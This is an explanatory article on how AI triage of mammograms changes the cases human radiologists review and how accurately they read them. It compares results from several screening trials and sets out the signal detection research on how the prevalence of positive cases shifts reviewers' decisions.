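# How AI pre-filtering changes the caseload and accuracy of human reviewers

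## What does AI pre-filtering do to the cases a human reviews?

AI pre-filtering, or triage, means using an AI system to sort cases before people see them, so that some cases get less human review or none. Hospitals, banks, security teams and companies that run AI agents all face a long stream of cases, few of which matter, and have a limited number of people qualified to judge them. If software settles the easy cases, people have fewer to review, and the mix of cases changes. The remaining queue, meaning the cases that still reach a person, may contain a higher share of true positives, of puzzling cases, or of both, and each case may arrive with the AI's label on it.

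The largest studies of this change come from breast cancer screening, which is also a good place to learn the vocabulary.

### Screening and its terms

In the German breast screening programme, women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms have four X-ray images taken, two views of each breast. Two radiologists read the images independently, a practice called double reading that is common in Europe. If either finds the exam suspicious, they both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this process at 12 sites in the PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Out of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled 41.9, biopsied 10.4 and diagnosed cancer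 in 6.2.

That last figure is the detected part of the prevalence, which is the share of cases that are truly positive. Interval cancers are those found after a negative screen and before the next appointment. In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an analysis of 122,969 Norwegian exams, double reading found cancer in 0.61% of exams, and interval cancers followed in another 0.17%. If there were no other cancers, these figures imply that double reading caught about 78% of cancers, which is its sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear.

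When few cases are positive, most of the cases that even a good reader flags can be false alarms. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, put the sensitivity of a single German radiologist at 87.2% and the specificity at 93.4%. (The sensitivity is overstated, because they counted only cancers that the programme had detected.) At those rates, a radiologist who screens 1,000 women, 6.2 of whom have cancer, will flag 5.4 of the women with cancer and about 66 healthy women. Only about one in 13 flagged women has cancer, which is why flagged cases go to a consensus conference. Low prevalence also explains the interest in triage. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all of their screening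 time on normal exams.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the most radical design, the AI closes low-risk cases without a human reading them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* was an early proposal of this kind. In one scenario in the Norwegian analysis, the AI scores every exam from 1 to 10, scores of 1 to 5 count as negative, and two radiologists read the rest, which halves the volume of reading. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) call this design a "gate-keeper" in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies. The gate-keepers in the review removed between 20% and 70% of exams, always in simulations on past data.

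A gentler design has at least one person read every exam but varies the number of readers. The main example is MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two people read each exam and, according to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images. Sossavi and colleagues report that only exams with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists, and that the marks appeared from a score of 8 upwards. Only the riskiest tier now gets a second reading, so no colleague can catch a mistake made by the reader of a lower-scoring exam.

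Tagging cases without removing any can also lead reviewers to split the queue themselves. In PRAIM, the AI labelled some exams "normal" in the radiologists' worklist, and the radiologists still read all of them. The AI viewer had a tab that listed only the normal-tagged exams, and Eisemann and colleagues learned that some radiologists worked through those and then switched to their other software for the rest.

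In the remaining design, the AI issues a warning only after a person has cleared a case. PRAIM included this too, under the name "safety net". When a radiologist cleared an exam that the AI rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the location of the finding, and the radiologist decided again. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) withheld the AI's opinion longer, until routine double reading had ended without a recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a variant in which radiologists do their first reading without seeing the AI's results, and every top-scoring exam is also added to the consensus meeting.

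AI warnings add cases to reviewers' work, and each added case is a disagreement between a person and the AI. In GEMINI, reviewers took a second look at 1,345 of 10,889 exams, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is 8.2 cancers per 1,000 re-reviewed exams (calculated from these counts), slightly below the 9.7 per 1,000 that routine reading had already found in the whole group. The AI had flagged all 1,345 exams as suspicious, but cancer was no more common among them than in ordinary screening, because the readers had already caught the cancers they could see. The rate was higher in PRAIM, which used a stricter alert that could appear after a single reader had cleared the exam. At least 91 of every 1,000 exams that triggered a visible alert led to a cancer diagnosis (204 of 2,233).

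Tagging and warning fit current professional advice more easily than closing cases does. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *ESR Essentials*, treat AI as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule. When AI closes a case, no radiologist opens the exam, so none can overrule the finding.

### Likely positives or ambiguous cases

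People use "triage" for two different rules. Filtering by risk removes the cases that are unlikely to be positive. Deferral by uncertainty lets the AI decide the cases it is confident are positive or negative, and sends the rest to a person.

Suppose 10,000 exams contain 60 cancers. The AI gives very low scores to 6,000 exams, which contain 2 of the cancers, and very high scores to 150 exams, which contain 30. The other 3,850 exams score in between and contain the remaining 28.

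Filtering by risk removes only the 6,000, leaving the reader 4,000 exams with 58 cancers. That is 14.5 per 1,000, up from 6 per 1,000 at the start. Deferral by uncertainty also removes the 150, leaving 3,850 exams with 28 cancers. The rate is then 7.3 per 1,000, barely higher than at the start, because the reader no longer sees the obvious cancers as well as the clearly healthy breasts.

Real data show much the same pattern. Leibig and colleagues simulated deferral with two thresholds on one score. The AI decided exams that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and radiologists decided the rest. Cancer was about as common in the exams left to radiologists as in the screening population.

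A Dutch group led by Sarah Verboom used a separate measure of confidence, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and a risk score alone can mislead. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes their test on 41,469 past exams, half of which served to set the thresholds and half to evaluate the result. The measure that worked best was the entropy of the AI's mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy in its standard form is

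H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Binary entropy peaks at 1 bit when the predicted probability of cancer, p, is 0.5, and falls to about 0.08 bits at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. A near-certain cancer and a near-certain normal exam therefore have the same low entropy, and both leave the human queue.

The AI was certain about 38% of the exams, and the rest went to radiologists. Cancer prevalence was similar in the two groups, at 9.8 per 1,000 certain exams and 8.6 per 1,000 uncertain ones, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The uncertain exams were harder for the AI, whose AUC (the chance that it scores a random cancer above a random normal exam) was 0.87 on them, compared with 0.96 on the certain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have their exams sent to radiologists. The AUCs don't show whether radiologists also find these exams harder.

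The two rules are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often group them together. Sossavi and colleagues, for example, put gate-keepers and deferral systems in a single triage category. The term "decision referral" has also been used for both. Leibig's group coined it for a simulation in which the AI decided the least and most suspicious exams, and the PRAIM team applied it to a later product from the same company, Vara. In PRAIM, however, radiologists kept the highly suspicious exams and first read them without the AI's opinion. Removing the normal-tagged exams from PRAIM would therefore leave a queue filtered by risk, which still includes the most suspicious exams. Findings about how readers behave in one type of queue may not hold in the other.

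### How much richer the queue becomes

PRAIM's counts are large enough to show how risk filtering changes prevalence. Its radiologists read every exam, so the last row of the table shows the queue they would have had if the AI had closed the exams it tagged as normal.

| Exams | Number | Detected cancers | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 461,818 | 2,881 | 6.2 |
| Tagged normal | 262,055 | 45 | 0.17 |
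| Not tagged normal | 199,763 | 2,836 | 14.2 |

A reader who reviews every exam sees a detectable cancer in about one of every 160. Among the exams left after AI pre-filtering, the rate is one in 70, or 2.3 times as high. These rates are calculated from the counts that Eisemann and colleagues report.

In general, if a filter removes a fraction f of all cases and a fraction m of the positives, prevalence in the remaining queue rises by the factor

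(1 − m) / (1 − f)

Here f is 56.7% and m is 1.6%, so prevalence rises by a factor of 2.3. In the Norwegian scenario that closes cases with scores of 1 to 5, humans read half the cases, which include nearly all the detected cancers, so prevalence about doubles.

Under the formula, even a perfect filter (m = 0) can enrich the queue by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), and PRAIM's enrichment was already close to that limit. Because cancer is rare, 98.6% of the exams in the remaining queue still had no detected cancer. For half of the queue to be cancers, a perfect filter would have to close nearly 99% of all exams. Saying that "the AI takes the easy cases" can therefore give the badly mistaken impression that, at these thresholds, a reader sees one tumour after another.

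The remaining queue is harder, and the same counts give a rough measure of how much. In 5% of the exams tagged normal and 20% of the others, at least one radiologist found something suspicious enough to send the exam to a consensus conference. Most of those suspicions were false alarms, so the healthy women left in the queue are disproportionately those whose images look worrying. A radiologist whose judgement had not changed would therefore have a lower specificity on this queue than on the full stream, because the easy normal exams are no longer included.

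The true cancer rate among exams the AI tagged as normal is at least 0.17 per 1,000. That figure leaves out any cancers the readers also missed, and interval cancers were not yet known. The tag may also have lowered the count, because a reader who sees "normal" in the worklist may look less carefully. Of the 45 cancers, 20 came from exams where at least one reader was using the AI viewer.

### Routes to a change in the reader

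The changes described so far are to the cases, and simulations of triage generally model only those changes. De Vries and colleagues point out that simulated workflows assume reader performance stays the same when workload changes. Leibig's group likewise left the interaction between radiologist and AI out of their model. The assumption that reader performance stays the same could fail in at least five ways.

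A reader who sees positives more often may shift her decision criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before calling a case positive. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied radiologists on a set in which half the women had cancer, a far higher proportion than in PRAIM's remaining queue. Difficulty can change separately from prevalence, as the Dutch deferral study shows, and harder cases may lead to more errors even if the reader's criterion stays the same. The visible label may also cause automation bias, the habit of giving an automated suggestion more weight than its accuracy justifies, and a "normal" label would bias the reader in the opposite direction from a warning.

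Routine exams take 30 to 60 seconds each to read, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. If the filter removes these quick exams, halving the number of exams saves less than half of the reading time, and the remaining hours include fewer easy stretches. The slowest effect is the loss of practice, because radiologists learn the range of normal breasts by looking at thousands of them, and a filter that works well removes most of those.

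## What happened to workload and accuracy when AI triaged mammography screening?

In the two trials where AI triage reduced radiologists' workload, they did 44% and 64% fewer readings, and screening still found more cancers than ordinary double reading. The radiologists read new exams under triage, so the results include any effect of triage on their behaviour, which simulations leave out. But the trials changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how well the radiologists read the exams left to them.

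### Taking away the second reader

The ScreenTrustCAD study, an early prospective study at a Stockholm hospital, tested a simpler design than triage, in which AI replaces one of the two radiologists on every exam (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and the AI independently read the exams of 55,581 women, and any of the three could send an exam to a consensus discussion. This let the researchers compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. The pair with AI flagged 21% more exams, but the radiologists in the consensus discussion dismissed so many of the false alarms that recalls were 4% lower than with two radiologists.

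MASAI also kept one radiologist on every exam, but added a second only for exams with the top AI score of 10. The image system randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored the exams in the first group. It was calibrated to put about a tenth of exams at each score from 1 to 10, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10.

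Radiologists could see the AI's score in the worklist and on the image monitor before they judged each exam. The AI's marks on suspicious areas were hidden until radiologists switched them on, which they were instructed to do only at the end of their reading. About 1% of exams carried an extra-high-risk flag, and under the protocol radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them, so they often overruled the AI.

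The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Each total is about 4,000 higher than the reading rules alone would produce, which is roughly what two extra readings per consensus meeting would add. Screening found 338 cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among the 52,872 controls (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group had 83 more recalls, with 76 more women who had cancer and 7 more who did not.

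A programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers in the two years after screening. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

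The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate (here, a rate 20% higher) and tested whether the data ruled that out. The data narrowly did, since the interval's upper limit was an 18% increase. Because the interval also includes no change, the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the counts but overstates the statistical evidence.

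Sensitivity did differ. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. The sensitivity figures follow directly from the counts:

- AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

About two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra detected cancers, and the rest from the smaller number of interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although randomisation should have made the numbers about equal. The most likely explanation is that AI-supported reading found tumours that were still undetected in the control group after two years. Some of those would have been found at a later screen and some might never have caused harm, but MASAI's results so far don't distinguish between the two.

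The benefit may have grown during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those women from the final counts leaves roughly 94 cancers in the AI group and 58 in the control group for the last quarter of the trial, or about 7 and 4.5 per 1,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to reading with AI and perhaps came to trust it more. That is plausible, but the gap widened partly because the control group's detection rate fell, and the counts are small enough for chance to explain the change.

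### Leaving low-risk exams unread

Every exam in MASAI still had a human reader. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which the AI closed low-risk exams without a human reader. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women. In this paired trial, each exam went through ordinary double reading and, in parallel, the AI strategy, so ordinary reading could still catch a cancer in an exam that the AI had closed.

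According to OncoDaily's summary of the trial, published under the same title, the AI was again Transpara. The AI alone closed the 19,917 exams that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists with AI support read each of the 11,384 that scored 8 to 10. Readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Detected cancers rose from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 exams.

Recalls rose too, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had agreed to accept an increase of up to 5%, so the abstract calls the recall rate "not noninferior". Allegretto's trade report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly describes the recall rate as achieving noninferiority.

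The changes in detection and recall also depended on the type of imaging. Digital mammography produces flat images, while digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin slices. Workload fell by similar amounts, 62.1% with mammography and 65.5% with tomosynthesis. Detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points with digital mammography, but both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis. The 17,333 women who had digital mammography therefore accounted for about 28 of the 30 additional cancers and essentially all the additional recalls.

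Both strategies covered the same exams, so the cancers missed because of the filter can be separated from the results in exams that radiologists still read. Together, the strategies found 252 cancers, including 54 that only the AI strategy found and 24 that only standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in exams that the AI had closed, and 9 of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams. The other 13 were in exams that radiologists had read with AI support. The table is calculated from these counts.

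| Exams | Number | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–7, closed by the AI | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Scores 8–10, read with AI support | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

The filter excluded 11 cancers, but in the remaining exams, readers with AI support found 41 more cancers than standard readers did. Known cancers were 2.6 times as common in those exams as in the full set, at about 21 per 1,000 exams compared with 8. These counts include only cancers that at least one strategy found, so any that both missed are absent from every row of the table.

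*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. This comparison is too generous to the AI because it omits 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using it. Including those, the totals are 24 with the AI and 54 without. The company adds that, for 91% of the cancers in closed exams, only one of the two standard readers had detected the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were subtle. It also states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving exams unread.

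### Savings calculated from exams that people still read

PRAIM and GEMINI kept two human readers on every exam and then calculated what would happen with fewer.

In PRAIM, an exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. Exams were not randomly assigned, and radiologists' choice of viewer sometimes depended on whether the AI had tagged the exam as normal. To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to exams that, given the pair of readers and the AI's tag, were about equally likely to be read with or without the viewer. After this correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

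The correction makes a large difference. In the raw counts, the AI group's detection rate was only slightly higher, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0, and its recall rate was also higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. More of the AI group's exams were tagged normal, which should have lowered its recall rate, so the higher raw rate presumably reflects which radiologists used the AI. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including a test with a placebo intervention, which showed almost no effect, as it should. Even so, PRAIM's recall result depends on statistical modelling in a way that MASAI's and AITIC's don't.

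PRAIM's "safety net" warning appeared on 2,233 exams that a radiologist had cleared, and radiologists accepted it on 1,077. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That seems too strong, because each warning followed only one reader's judgement, and the other reader may have flagged the same exam. But the 204 cancers are 12% of all those found in the AI group, so the warnings could account for a good part of the gain in detection even if the other reader would have caught some of those cancers.

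In a hypothetical analysis, the researchers treated every exam tagged normal as closed, with no recall and no cancer found. Human reading would fall by 56.7%. Detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15.0% lower. Little detection would be lost because recalling women whose exams were tagged normal rarely found cancer. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 had cancer (about one in 95), compared with about one in six of the other women they recalled.

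Like other simulations, this one assumes that the radiologists' judgement doesn't change. It also assumes that each reading avoided saves the same amount of time, although PRAIM's radiologists already spent less time on exams that the AI had tagged normal.

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen tested one use of AI live and simulated others. In the live part, humans took a further look at exams that only the AI would have recalled. This found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine reading, but increased workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. The reduction in workload came from a simulation in which the AI replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that no recall was necessary.

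De Vries and colleagues estimated that the live and simulated steps together would raise detection by 10.4%, leave recalls almost unchanged and cut human readings by up to 31%. They specified 17 workflows in advance, and the results depended heavily on the settings. The simulated workflow that reduced readings most cut them by 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. A more cautious version cut readings by 37%, found every cancer that routine reading had found and reduced recalls by 12.2%. These estimates exclude the women whose mammograms the AI could not handle, about a tenth of those sent to it.

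### Comparing the designs

The table compares the main results. In the last three columns, the figure before each arrow is for standard double reading and the figure after it is for the design with AI. PRAIM's rates are adjusted.

| Study and design | Women | Human readers per exam with AI | Human readings | Cancers per 1,000 women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, randomised | 105,934 | One for scores 1–9, two for 10 | −44.2% | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% |
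| AITIC, paired | 31,301 | None for scores 1–7, two for 8–10 | −63.6% | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |
| PRAIM, observational | 461,818 | Two | No planned reduction | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| PRAIM, hypothetical | Same women | None if tagged normal, otherwise two | −56.7% | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.3% |
| GEMINI, live review | 10,889 | Two, plus a review if only the AI suggests recall | +6% | 9.7 → 10.7 | 4.5% → 5.0% |
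| GEMINI, main simulation | Same women | One or two, plus the same review | Up to −31% | 9.7 → 10.7 | Almost unchanged |
| ScreenTrustCAD, paired | 55,581 | One | −50% | 4.5 → 4.7 | 2.9% → 2.8% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, averaged the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study called AI-STREAM, and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55). The review advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. The same objection applies to averaging the rows here, since closing exams, removing the second reader and adding a warning can all raise detection for different reasons.

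The workload column also needs care, because readings vary in how much work they take and someone has to arbitrate when two readers disagree. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an analysis of two screening centres, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings, but the number of disputed or flagged exams that needed arbitration rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If each arbitration takes as long as five readings, the savings in reading time shrink to 36% and 44%. GEMINI's 31% saving also depends on arbitration. It is based on one person settling each disputed exam, and falls to 19% with three people.

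In MASAI, the AI group had 2,023 consensus meetings and the control group had 1,958, so little of the work saved on reading moved to meetings. But in AITIC, recall rates suggest that about 220 more women needed follow-up examinations, which are not included in the count of screen readings.

The additional cancers are also not all equally worth finding. Some are in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never will. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and the number of low-grade ductal in situ cancers was the same in both groups. In AITIC, the number of invasive cancers rose by 10.1% and in situ cancers by 35%. PRAIM's gain was the most skewed toward in situ cancers. Their detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which accounted for more than half of the total increase, and the rise in invasive cancers was small enough to be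 due to chance. This is a reason to give MASAI's result more weight than PRAIM's, even though PRAIM had over four times as many women.

### Why the totals can't isolate the human reader

A whole workflow's detection rate depends on which exams the filter removes, what the AI shows the reader and what the reader does with the remaining exams. Readers' accuracy on the remaining exams concerns only the last of these.

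AITIC comes closest to an answer, because radiologists read the same 11,384 higher-scoring exams under both strategies. With AI support and a filtered queue, they found 228 cancers, 22% more than the 187 that standard readers found. The reported rates imply that they also recalled about 1,720 women, all from those exams. The standard readers recalled about 1,500 women from all 31,301 exams, including at least 11 whose exams the AI closed. The AI-supported readers therefore recalled women more often on the same images, and the 14.8% rise in total recalls understates the increase.

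A filter can't directly increase recalls, since closing an exam can only remove a recall. In PRAIM's hypothetical analysis, where readers' decisions stay fixed, leaving exams unread makes recalls 15.0% lower than in the control group. In AITIC, where radiologists made new decisions, recalls rose by almost the same percentage. The two studies differ in software, country and what the readers saw, so comparing them doesn't measure how triage affects readers' behaviour, but it shows that a calculation from old decisions could wrongly predict even whether recalls rise or fall.

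AI marks alone might explain the change in AITIC. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, studied AI as support for ordinary double reading in Córdoba. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study with this design, covering 11,998 women, in which detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recall rose from 6.2% to 6.6%, while the amount of reading did not fall. Its control group was historical, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In AI-STREAM, where one radiologist normally reads each exam, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls.

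If support alone can raise detection that much, a rise in a triage trial is no evidence that filtering makes people read better, and only weak evidence that it does no harm. Suppose a filtered queue caused radiologists to miss 5% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, while the marks helped them find 20% more. The total would still rise by 14%, which would mask the loss.

Radiologists' recall decisions also depend on whether a colleague or only the AI flagged the exam. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone flagged 1,898 exams, and consensus discussion led to 87 recalls, or 4.6%. When at least one radiologist had flagged the exam, the figure was 40%. Some of that gap is expected, because the AI-only flags included fewer cancers. But 22% of the women recalled on an AI-only flag had cancer, compared with 15% of those recalled after a radiologist's flag, which suggests that the radiologists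 required more evidence to act on an AI-only flag. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists less likely to recall the woman. The number of cancers the AI helped to find therefore depended partly on how much the radiologists trusted it.

Randomisation doesn't solve this problem in MASAI, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible score, the marks and the instruction about extra-high-risk exams all at once. The same 16 radiologists also read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's exams to read. This helps keep differences between radiologists out of the comparison, but any slow change in their skill or habits would carry over into the control group, and the comparison would partly cancel it out.

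None of the five studies had an arm in which radiologists read a filtered queue without any information from the AI, so the studies can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's output. MASAI's designers wanted the two to work together. Hernström and colleagues describe the visible scores as a way to introduce a "beneficial bias": radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring exams and common among high-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second.

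## Do reviewers judge differently when positive cases become more common?

Two decades of visual search experiments suggest that MASAI's designers were right to expect the prevalence of cancer to affect readers' judgments. People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. A filter that removes negative cases should therefore make reviewers more willing to flag the remaining cases. But nearly all of the experiments compared much larger differences in prevalence than a screening filter produces, and a 2026 experiment on deferred cases found the opposite effect.

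### Skill and willingness to flag

Two equally skilled reviewers can have very different error rates if one is more willing to call a case positive. Signal detection theory separates skill from this willingness. Suppose each exam gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions of healthy exams form a bell curve around a low average, and impressions of exams with cancer form another around a higher average. The curves overlap, so the reviewer has to pick a cut-off and flag every exam that looks more suspicious than that.

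Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. If both curves have the same width (the "equal-variance" model), a reader's sensitivity and false-positive rate are enough to calculate both. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

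d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. A d′ of 0 means the reader is guessing. A positive c means the reader leans towards clearing exams, and a negative c towards flagging them. The average German radiologist described earlier, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%, has a d′ of 2.64 and a c of 0.19.

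The best place for the cut-off depends on prevalence and on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the prevalence, and let the likelihood ratio be how many times more often an impression comes from an exam with cancer than from a healthy one. A reader who wants to minimise the total cost of her errors should flag an exam when its likelihood ratio exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

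The term (1 − p)/p is the odds against cancer before the reader looks at the image. In PRAIM, those odds were 159 to 1 among all exams and 69 to 1 among the exams not tagged normal. A miss and a false alarm each do the same harm in both queues, so the threshold falls by a factor of 2.3, the same factor by which prevalence rises. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.7. The reader should then flag not only exams that look somewhat more like cancer than like healthy tissue, as before filtering, but also some that look slightly more like healthy tissue.

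A reader who makes this shift is as careful as before. If she weighs missed cancers against false alarms in the same way, she still flags every woman whose probability of cancer is above about 1%, but more of the women in her queue now meet that standard. Her sensitivity rises and her specificity falls, while her d′ stays the same.

People follow this rule only loosely. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

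### What happens when targets are rare

The tendency to miss rare targets is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that at low prevalence, searchers also raise fewer false alarms, answer "absent" faster, and look at fewer objects in each image. Low prevalence therefore affects both how suspicious an object must look before a searcher reports it and how soon the searcher stops looking.

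Training doesn't remove the effect. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites that result and one on radiologists as evidence that professionals are susceptible.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) studied radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workflow, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each inserted exam was read by one of 14 radiologists. Nine months later, six of them each read all 100 exams in a single session of about three hours.

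The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. In the session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible in images that someone had cleared.

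Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is weaker because the low-prevalence readings took place in a clinic and the high-prevalence readings in a laboratory. They argue that lack of effort is unlikely to explain the misses, since readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But a false alarm in the laboratory does not lead to a biopsy, and signal detection theory predicts that readers will lower their threshold when false alarms have less serious consequences, even if prevalence stays the same. Some of the difference may therefore come from the setting.

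Experiments that vary only prevalence support the idea of a shifting criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not clearly different from zero. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average criterion shift may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

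The shift was also about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told participants after each trial whether they were right. This matters for screening because a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer two years later or never. Lyu and colleagues asked 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, to spot abnormal white blood cells called blasts, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Partway through each block of trials, the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% without warning. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast, though the professionals' criterion moved less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

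However, knowing the base rate can take the place of feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who were told the prevalence before each block shifted their criterion without being told whether their answers were right. A radiologist who knows that software has removed the healthiest half of the exams may therefore shift at once, while one who doesn't know may keep reading as before. Blood laboratories in many large hospitals already filter cases in stages. An automated analyser makes the first pass, a technologist sees images with a higher share of abnormal cells, and a pathologist sees a set with a still higher share, although both people may know that abnormal cells are less common in the original samples.

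Reviewers can also carry habits from an earlier caseload into a new one. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin-lesion images, a block of low-prevalence trials with feedback made people more conservative (less willing to call an image positive) in the next block. The professionals in the blood-cell study started out conservative even at 50% prevalence, perhaps because blasts are rarer in their daily work.

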